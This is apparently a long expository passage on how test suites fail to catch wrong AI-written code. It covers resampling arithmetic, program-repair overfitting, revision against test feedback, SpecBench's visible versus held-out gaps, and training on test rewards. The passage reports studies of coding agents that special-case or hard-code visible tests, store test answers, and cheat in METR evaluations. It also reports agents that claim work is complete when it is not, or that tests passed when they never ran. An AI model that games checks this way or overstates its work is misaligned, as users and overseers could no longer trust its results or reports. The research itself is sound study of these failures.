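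More samples do not change either figure. Write $q = p + (1-p)f$ for the chance that one program passes, either because it is correct or because the suite misses its fault. For the first pass to come on try $k$ with a correct program, the first $k-1$ programs must fail and the next must be correct, which has probability $(1-q)^{k-1}p$. Adding this up over the first $K$ tries, and dividing by the chance that anything passes in that time, gives

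$$\frac{p\,\dfrac{1-(1-q)^K}{q}}{1-(1-q)^K} = \frac{p}{q}$$

and $K$ cancels. What grows with $K$ is the chance of getting some program accepted. On the harder task this is 11% after one try, 68% after ten and 99.7% after fifty, and each time there is a 91% chance that the accepted program is wrong.

Better tests make a passing program more likely to be correct. If $f$, the share of wrong programs that pass, falls to 0.01, a passing program on the harder task is correct about half the time. At an $f$ of 0.001, it is correct 91% of the time. A proof checker that accepts no wrong programs has an $f$ of zero, so resampling against one can continue indefinitely without a wrong program passing.

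### Easy and hard tasks together

A team usually has many tasks and doesn't know in advance which ones the model finds hard. Suppose the team has 2,000 tasks, half like the 30% task and half like the 1% task, and stops work on each one as soon as a program passes.

| Tries allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted program | Correct | Wrong | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 479 | 310 | 169 | 65% |
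| 3 | 1,043 | 635 | 408 | 61% |
| 10 | 1,675 | 866 | 809 | 52% |
| 30 | 1,969 | 900 | 1,069 | 46% |
| No limit | 2,000 | 903 | 1,097 | 45% |

The share of accepted programs that are correct falls with more tries, even though it stays at 81% for easy tasks and 9% for hard ones. After one try, most accepted programs are for easy tasks. Soon most easy tasks have an accepted program, so later tries mostly add programs for hard tasks. Going from ten tries to no limit adds 37 correct programs and 288 wrong ones.

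The number of failures before a pass therefore helps predict whether the passing program is correct. A program that passes on the first try is correct 65% of the time, but one that passes after nine failures is correct only about 19% of the time, because by then the task is probably hard. A log that records only "all tests passed" omits the number of failures.

### Passing patches in automated program repair

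Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem well before language models. GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, and examined every patch that passed.

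| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a patch that really passes the tests | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that really pass | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Many of the reported fixes failed because the software that ran the tests was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. For PHP, a programming language, the patched version of PHP ran the script that checked the patch, so a bad patch could make the script report success.

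The suites were also weak. Of the 110 GenProg patches that really passed, 105 were wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting code or making a function return early. Typically, one test exposed a defect in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the suite pass. One such patch removed a check against integer overflow and reopened a security hole in libtiff. Another left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files. The researchers also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, which is at least as good as any of the other tools.

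They then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again wherever it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After the researchers added tests for those as well, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch at all. A later tool, SPR, could reach correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were within GenProg's range. When $p$ is zero, better tests can replace a wrong answer with no answer, but they can't produce a right one. (Qi and colleagues also note that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of behaviour with no bug to fix.)

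In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured the same weakness with held-out tests. They collected 998 faulty student submissions from an introductory C course. Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the requirements and one that the researchers generated with a tool from a reference solution. GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) repaired programs until they passed the instructor's suite, and the researchers then ran the generated suite on the repaired programs.

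The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. These percentages don't measure how many patches were correct, and each held-out suite had only six to ten tests. Patches did worse on the held-out tests when the tools had fewer of the instructor's tests to work with. Programs that had passed most of the instructor's tests before the repair were more likely to pass fewer held-out tests afterward than to pass more. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students.

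*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined 1,104 search spaces, which are the sets of patches that a tool can try. These typically contained at most one correct patch per defect, while wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. If a search tries one correct patch and 100 wrong passing ones in random order, the first to pass is correct about 1% of the time. Larger search spaces contained correct patches for more defects, but could still lead a tool to find fewer correct patches, because it had more candidates to test and more wrong patches passed before it reached the correct one.

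Wu and colleagues warn against applying these ratios to other systems. The older tools edited programs mechanically, often by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. A language model proposes changes that resemble what programmers write, so its $p$ is probably much higher on most tasks. The formula still applies, and $p$ is still low for some tasks.

### How far a weaker model can get by sampling

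If resampling worked well enough, a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying more often. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; later presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, which served as the filter. Programs that passed were then judged on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have the same tasks and many more tests.

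Both larger suites come from the EvalPlus project. As Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, EvalPlus first has a language model write sample inputs for a task. A program then mutates these inputs, for instance by altering numbers or shuffling lists. According to Wu and colleagues, EvalPlus discards inputs that the task doesn't allow and takes the expected outputs from a reference implementation.

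Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. For each model, they compared single-try accuracy with the share of passing programs that were correct, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited samples. The lower a model's single-try accuracy, the more often its passing programs were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families.

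This limits what resampling can achieve. If 85% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, it can't match a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on its first try, however many samples it draws. Several of the models could not match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy for this reason.

By the formula, a lower $p$ is enough to raise the error share, so the trend would appear even if every model's wrong programs passed the tests equally often. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. The trend alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

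Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The researchers read ten of the wrong programs that passed. One was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. Another program couldn't handle an empty list, and a third used a loop that was too slow for large inputs. Wrong programs that passed also followed style instructions, such as how to write variable names, less often than correct programs did.

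### When to stop sampling

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many samples a user should allow if wrong programs do harm. They scored a correct program as 1 and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed the tests. A task on which nothing passed scored 0, and drawing more samples carried no penalty. For each limit up to 200 samples, they shuffled the stored samples 1,000 times and averaged the score.

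With a cost of 4, the best limit was at most five samples for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough cost, the best limit was zero, because even the first passing program did more harm than good on average. The break-even point follows from the scoring. If $s$ is the correct share among accepted programs and $C$ is the cost of a wrong one, accepting programs pays only when

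$$s - C(1-s) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > \frac{C}{1+C}$$

With a penalty of 4 for each wrong program, more than 80% of the accepted programs must be correct for the score to be positive. In the invented mixture of 2,000 tasks, a single try yields 310 correct and 169 wrong programs, for a score of 310 − 4 × 169 = −366, so the team would do better without the model. With a penalty of 1, the best limit is three tries.

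The cause is again the mix of easy and hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a model with two kinds of task to their results for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this fit, 58% of the tasks were easy, and Llama solved them with probability 0.87 and the hard ones with probability 0.13. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. A program that passes is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task but 37% of the time on a hard one. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so most second tries are on hard tasks.

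For the Code Llama and Command families, the error share rose much more slowly with the number of tries, so the best limit on tries was much higher, especially when a wrong program did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

The user also has to estimate how much harm a wrong program would do, because the experiment provides no evidence about which value fits a given workplace. A wrong program that a reviewer will probably catch does less harm than one that goes straight into a payment system.

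The tasks are single functions that a competent programmer could write in minutes, and none of the models is newer than 2024. Today's leading models would probably solve nearly all of these tasks on the first try, so resampling would help little. The same pattern could still appear on work that those models find hard, but this experiment doesn't measure it. The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tests can also give wrong results. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that had passed the original tests failed the larger suite, mostly because the suite compared large numbers incorrectly. Some other tasks don't specify how to handle an empty list, so a program marked wrong may just handle it differently. But if the larger suites still miss faults, the true error shares are higher than reported.

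People wrote the tests used as the filter, and those tests rejected no correct programs. Tests written by a model are likely to accept more wrong programs and reject more correct ones. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that used generated tests to filter patches for 449 repository tasks. Of the first patches that passed, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the benchmark's held-out tests. In a separate study on SWT-Bench, 47.8% of the patches that generated tests accepted were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the tests rejected four-fifths of all correct patches. A resampling loop can make up for such rejections by drawing more programs, but each extra draw can also produce a wrong program that passes.

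### Choosing by agreement

Resampling returns the first program that passes. An alternative is to sample many programs and compare their outputs. Correct programs agree on every input that has only one right answer, but wrong programs can fail in many different ways, so the largest group with matching outputs has a good chance of being correct.

Of 1,000 programs for the task that the model solves 1% of the time, ten are correct and 99 are wrong but pass the suite. If the 99 are split evenly among 20 mistakes, each mistake accounts for about five programs, so the ten correct ones form the largest group. Picking at random from the passing programs then succeeds 9% of the time, while picking from the largest group succeeds every time. But if the 99 are split evenly between two mistakes, each wrong group has about 50 programs, and picking from the largest group fails every time.

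CodeT, a method from 2022, has a model write both programs and tests and looks for agreement between them. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler vote. One model writes up to 200 programs for a task, another writes up to 100 tests, and the program that passes the most tests is chosen. A correct program can therefore be chosen despite failing a few faulty tests, whereas requiring it to pass every test would rule it out.

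Using more tests led to better choices of program. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, the gain was 11 percentage points for programs by Llama 3 8B and 5 points for those by Llama 3 70B. The gain was larger on harder problems, although that comparison left out problems for which no program in the batch was correct. To make it practical to generate many tests, Ma and colleagues trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, on tests that correct programs pass and wrong ones fail. They compared it with CodeT, using the larger test suites to score results on HumanEval and MBPP. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark that regularly adds new problems.

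| Benchmark | Model that writes the programs | No selection | CodeT | CodeRM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 65.3% | 72.0% |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o mini | 83.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| MBPP+ | Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4o mini | 71.6% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 3 8B | 12.0% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o mini | 34.8% | 35.1% | 39.2% |

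On HumanEval+, selection with CodeRM-8B raised Llama 3 8B's score above the 67.8% that GPT-3.5 scored without selection, but not above Llama 3 70B's 73.7%. So a weak model can overtake a somewhat better one if it has a good way to choose among its programs. This qualifies the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe, which applies to a fixed filter that accepts or rejects each program separately, whereas the vote adds new information. On LiveCodeBench, where the model is usually wrong, neither method improved the score much.

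The extra tests help most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose each test has a 60% chance of favouring the correct program over a wrong rival. A majority of 100 independent tests then picks the correct program about 97% of the time. If all 100 depend on the same interpretation of the task, they are right or wrong together, and the probability stays at 60%. Ma and colleagues show the test writer both the task and a candidate program, so a fault in the program can more easily end up in the tests. In one pairing of models, extra computation lowered the score. They compare this result to earlier evidence that a very large batch can include wrong programs that happen to mislead the judge.

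An earlier form of voting had less encouraging results. Smith and colleagues combined several patches for the same bug, which reduced overfitting only slightly.

Voting also always returns a program. If all 200 are wrong, it returns the wrong program with the most votes, whereas a strict filter might have returned nothing.

### Disagreement as a warning

Knowing that a model has failed at a task is sometimes more useful than getting the best available program for it. Valentin and colleagues detect such failures with a form of differential testing that compares the model's samples with one another.

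They define incoherence, $I$, as the chance that two independently drawn programs differ on an input drawn at random, and error, $E$, as the chance that one such program gives a wrong output. If each input has only one right output, two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so

$$I \le E + E = 2E$$

If pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the error must be at least 15%.

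Valentin and colleagues drew ten programs per task from each of 16 language models and ran them on generated inputs. The programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made any errors. Drawing 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94.

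The method never raises a false alarm if each input has exactly one right output. The ambiguous empty-list tasks don't meet that condition, because two reasonable programs may handle an empty list differently. Even then, the disagreement reveals a question about the task that somebody should answer.

Disagreement is a reason for a resampling loop to stop and hand the task to a person, which keeps some hard tasks out of the accepted set. Agreement is weaker evidence. After 300 random comparisons without a difference, a tester can be 95% confident that the programs disagree on fewer than 1% of comparisons, by the same arithmetic as the $3/N$ rule. But the inequality gives only a lower limit on the error, so $I$ can be zero even if every program has the same fault, as when all versions of the nights function divide by 86,400.

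## Revising code against test feedback

Disagreement between samples can show that a program is wrong, but a failed test can also help to fix it. The failure message usually contains the input, the expected result and the actual result, so each round of revision gives the model a little more information about the test suite.

Resampling changes neither $p$, the chance that a program is correct, nor $f$, the suite's false-pass rate. Revision should raise $p$, because the model can use test failures to correct its mistakes. But it can also raise $f$, because a wrong program is more likely to pass tests that the model has already seen.

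Take the earlier task with $p$ at 0.3 and $f$ at 0.1, where 81% of passing programs are correct. If feedback raises $p$ to 0.5 and leaves $f$ alone, the share rises to 91%. If feedback also raises $f$ to 0.5, the share is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

The model solves more tasks than it did at the start, but a third of the programs that pass the tests are wrong, up from a fifth.

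### Three rounds with the hotel function

Suppose the hotel's test suite contains tests for the three January stays and a fourth for the night of 29 March, with the correct expected value of 1. The model has access to every test result.

| Round | What the function does | 5–6 January | 12–19 January | 30 January–2 February | 29–30 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Expected* | *1* | *7* | *3* | *1* |
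| 1 | Divides the seconds by 3,600 | 24 | 168 | 72 | 23 |
| 2 | Divides the seconds by 86,400 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, general repair | Numbers the days of the calendar and subtracts | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, special case | Divides by 86,400, but returns 1 for the stay of 29–30 March 2026 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Both versions from the third round pass. The last failure message gave the two dates, the expected 1 and the actual 0, which is all the model needs to write the special case. To write the general repair, it has to work out why the answer was 0, and the message doesn't mention clocks. (There was a clue in the first round, when the function returned 24 for one single night and 23 for the other.)

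For a held-out booking on 28 March 2027, the next short day, the general repair returns 1 and the special case returns 0. The special case still bills the week from 26 March to 2 April 2026 as six nights.

Some narrow repairs are harder to spot. The model could round up instead of down, which would pass all four tests and give the right answer every spring. But 25 October 2026 has 25 hours, so a guest who stays that one night would pay for two. A reviewer could easily mistake this version for a general repair.

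### How much feedback helps

Test feedback raises success rates. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes tests, runs its code and revises it. All three models in the experiment improved, mostly in the early and middle rounds. DeepSeek improved the most and was also less likely to stop the first time its code passed the tests it had written.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) measured how much the source of the tests matters. One agent reads the issue and writes a test, which must fail on the old code. The system then freezes the test so that a second agent, which writes the patch, cannot edit it. The second agent can revise its patch up to five times using the test's output. In one Django issue, the patch should have rejected an argument of the wrong type, but it skipped the check when the argument was an empty list. The test supplied an empty list, and the agent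 corrected the condition.

The table gives the share of tasks resolved, averaged over three runs.

| Tests that supply the feedback | GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 on SWE-bench Pro | Qwen 3.5 35B on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| Written by Qwen | – | – | 57.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 85.7% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests | 89.7% | 73.4% | 69.4% |

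Human-written tests, in the last row, added about eight points on Verified and twelve on Pro. GPT-5.6's own tests added half as much on Verified and almost nothing on Pro. The median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for Verified, so a single test of one behaviour probably leaves more of a Pro task unchecked.

The last row overstates how much good tests would improve the code itself, because the same tests also grade it. OpenAI's audits found that some of these tests require names and features the task doesn't state, and an agent that sees the failure can supply them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a similar mixture of causes when agents worked through a series of requests on one project. Leaving the human-written tests for earlier requests in the project raised success by four to five points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The tests helped agents keep old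 features working and also revealed names and conventions that later requests assumed.

*TDFlow* (2025) reports that its system solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when given human-written tests. The paper describes this as close to human performance at making given tests pass, and concludes that the remaining difficulty is writing good tests. A team with a new feature request would still have to write those tests.

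Existing tests can also help if someone selects the relevant ones. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), a small set of regression tests chosen for the issue raised the resolution rates of two agents by 8.0% to 9.4% and reduced cost and steps. Combining such a set with tests generated for the issue improved results for the repair system Agentless by 9.4% to 12.9%.

### Revising against tests that a model wrote

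Reflexion, a 2023 method, had a model write its own tests, run its program against them and describe what had gone wrong before trying again. It stopped as soon as a program passed, so when the model's tests missed a fault, it returned the faulty program.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on real projects in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*. Wu and colleagues cite the first patches from this experiment, which covered 449 repository tasks. Of those patches, 220 failed their generated test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had up to 15 rounds to revise the failed patches or their tests.

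| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Passed the generated test | Failed the hidden tests | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Added by revision | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |
| After revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |

Eight of the 22 new passes were correct, but one of them had already been correct before revision, and revision broke two other correct patches. The net gain was five tasks. GPT-4o's error share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

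One of the overfitted patches was for a bug in Django, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch converted that value correctly but displayed a blank placeholder for any value that could not be written as JSON. The hidden tests required Django to display such values unchanged.

The 63.6% doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone. The 220 tasks that reached revision are probably harder than the rest, and on hard tasks, programs that pass only after earlier attempts fail are often wrong even when they come from resampling. A fair comparison would have resampled programs for the same 220 tasks. Some of the generated tests were also faulty, and Ahmed and colleagues did not separate patches that overfit a sound test from patches that passed a faulty one.

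Wrong patches still passed when the tests and debugging information were hidden. Claude could see only whether its patch had passed, and eight of the 14 patches that passed were wrong. A pass or fail result contains no date or expected value for the model to copy, but the loop still uses it to choose which patch to keep. When Claude could see everything, it could also change the test, but in 18 of the 22 successful revisions it changed only the code.

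Giving the models the hidden tests helped less than one might expect. Claude resolved only about 14 more of the 449 issues, and 13 of the 223 patches that passed the revealed tests broke behavior covered by the regression tests. These models are now old, and GPT-5.6 gained much more from the same kind of information in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

In the same experiment, feedback from Qwen's tests lowered Qwen's own score from 61.2% to 57.3%, or about 20 tasks out of 500. Qwen wrote a valid test, one that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, for only 22.2% of the issues, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6. An agent may break a correct patch by revising it to pass a wrong test. The repair agent could submit a patch that failed a test it judged faulty, but this did not prevent the loss.

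Having two agents with separate contexts write the test and the patch was not enough either, because both used the same model. Tao and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen to write tests and another to repair code. The share of issues with a valid test rose to 62.2%, and the trained pair resolved 72.6% of the tasks. Of the 11.4 points gained over the original model, 7.1 came from a better first patch and 4.3 from the feedback. The comparison did not hold computation equal, since the pair used more than the original model.

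### Do agents need to write tests at all?

An agent can resolve many issues without writing a new test file. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of the issues and wrote test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 63.4% and wrote test files for 97.6%. The models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also reran the same models with different instructions.

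| Model | Instruction | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in resolved issues is statistically significant. But the 95% interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may have helped. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it resolved 27 new issues but no longer resolved 27 old ones.

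The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out pieces of code, so the experiment concerns only new test files. Many of these files checked very little, and the agents often used them to see what the program did. On the issues that Claude Opus 4.5 resolved with the help of test files, the files contained about 20 statements that printed a value and five that checked one.

*FeatureArc* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and has agents add features to a project in stages. In 73.8% of the stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. The hidden tests for the new feature passed in 52.7% of those stages, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the agent finished with its own tests failing, the hidden tests passed 45.2% of the time. Passing its own tests was therefore weak evidence that the agent had succeeded. It was even weaker evidence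 when the previous stage had failed, because the hidden tests then passed in only 24.5% of the stages where the agent's own tests passed. Difficult projects probably account for part of that drop, but the agents also rarely noticed their earlier errors.

### SpecBench

The larger the program, the less likely anyone is to read all of it, and the more a team relies on tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building 30 programs from written specifications. The reference implementations range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

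Each task has a visible test suite, which the agent can run any number of times, and a held-out suite. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features as real use would. For a database that uses the query language SQL, the visible tests separately check the commands for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A held-out test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference implementation passes both suites.

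The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several open models. An outer program repeatedly asked each agent for a better version. The researchers tried three search methods, two of which used the visible score to decide which version to keep.

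All the frontier agents came close to a full score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out score was 43 to 48 points below its visible score, whichever search method it used. The gap was larger for weaker models, although their visible scores were nearly as high.

The gap grows by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size (27 in one of the paper's charts). This figure describes the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, and it measures size by the reference implementation. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the sizes of two programs, then

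$$\Delta_{90}(L_2) - \Delta_{90}(L_1) \approx 28 \log_{10}\frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

so doubling the size adds about eight points. In tasks under 10,000 lines the largest gap was 21 points, and in tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out one. Size is a rough guide, however. With an $R^2$ of 0.21, it accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

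The larger programs also had thinner tests for their size.

| Size of reference implementation | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| 25,000 lines or more | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

A team that wrote tests in proportion to its code would probably still see an increase, though perhaps a slower one, because the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

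Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features to see whether they would close the gap. For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, it rose by 25 points, and for several other tasks it hardly changed. Such tests seem to help when the agent could have combined the features correctly but had no signal to do so, and to help less when the combination is hard to build.

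More rounds did not reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was how fast the program ran by itself, and the hidden score was how fast a whole model trained with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score was 26.4 points higher than the share that improved on the hidden score. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

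### Intent to game or failure to generalise

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, a term for scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare, although the term suggests that the agents meant to cheat. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together. For example, one SQL database had separate code for each command, with no shared record of which columns a join had created. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

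An honest but imperfect program would show a gap as well. Suppose each feature has a 95% chance of working in any given test, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs five features passes with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

which is a gap of 18 points without any attempt to fit the tests.

A compiler from outside the benchmark supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 186,000 lines of it under human supervision, and it was tested against a large public suite of C programs during development, never against SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for a C compiler and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which the public suite did not test for. The result also shows that SpecBench's gap isn't purely about combining features, since 61 of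 the 299 held-out tests for this task check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs.

Other benchmarks show a similar mixture. *AgentSWE* (2026) asks coding agents to build other agents. Eleven runs that built one from scratch scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. The paper describes only one of the eleven as hard-coding its visible cases. Across all the from-scratch runs, 58.1% of the held-out executions that the researchers traced failed, nearly always with an error or a timeout, which looks more like fragile code than deliberate fitting to the visible cases. But when the task was to improve an existing agent, 14 of 25 runs fitted it to the visible cases. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents asked to write a library left it incomplete when they had no tests. When they had the tests, they wrote a demo that passed and left the library unused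 or missing.

A search that keeps the highest-scoring program can select a bad one, whatever the agent intended. In one SpecBench run, the agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. The search kept it because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the held-out ones.

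But deliberate gaming can be common enough to distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The evaluation estimates the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time.

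| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A model can also learn to cheat during training that rewards passing tests.

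The cause makes little difference to someone who uses the program, because the March guest stays for free whether the code contains a special case or an honest mistake. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because better isolation of the tests can prevent some cheating but won't help an agent that cannot make the features work together.

### Treating a pass as completion

Agents often stop revising their code too early. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) found that they typically stop once the public tests or their own tests pass, and seldom because time has run out. For the same model and step, failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones. One agent running Claude Fable 5.1 built a web page layout engine that passed every public test but gave floats, the boxes that text flows around, the wrong size. The public suite had two tests of float layout, compared with 22 in the hidden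 suite. In many other failures, the session contained evidence of the defect, but the agent explained it away or ignored it.

After passing narrow tests, an agent can claim more in its final report than those tests showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected false or unsupported claims from agents' reports, and 235 of these claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one task, new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all needed the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped tables whose keys were already in the new form, even if their indexes were missing.

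An agent may claim success when the tests never ran. Gao describes a Django repair in which the agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed. Both suites stopped with an error before reaching the relevant tests, but the agent reported the issue as fixed.

Whether a model submits a solution is a poor indicator of the solution's quality. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an experiment with four models and 1,750 runs, in which one model submitted a solution every time but resolved 44% of its tasks.

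Asking an agent to check its work again doesn't always help. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, a developer asked an agent to go through a finished task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reviewed the documents and the code, ran its checks and reported that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried to add an IP address, and the program failed because the database had no column for it.

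## Training models on test results

Resampling and revision affect which program a user gets, but they don't change the model. Developers also train models on test results, and an error in the tests can then affect programs the model writes for different tasks.

Developers use two main methods to train models on test results. In rejection sampling, a model writes several programs for each task, and the developers train a model further on the programs that pass. In reinforcement learning, the test result becomes a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and each update makes rewarded programs more likely and the others less likely. If a correct program fails its tests, rejection sampling only discards it, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to write it.

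### One update with faulty tests

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In the method it describes, a model writes a group of programs for one task, and each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs that had a positive advantage.

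Suppose a model writes eight versions of a hotel's function for counting nights, and two of them are correct. The test suite covers only winter stays and requires an exact error message when the dates are in the wrong order.

| Program | Advantage with perfect tests | Advantage with this suite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the expected message | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Correct, with a different message | +0.75 | −0.25 |
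| Wrong, gives away the night of 29 March | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Each of five other wrong programs | −0.25 | −0.25 |

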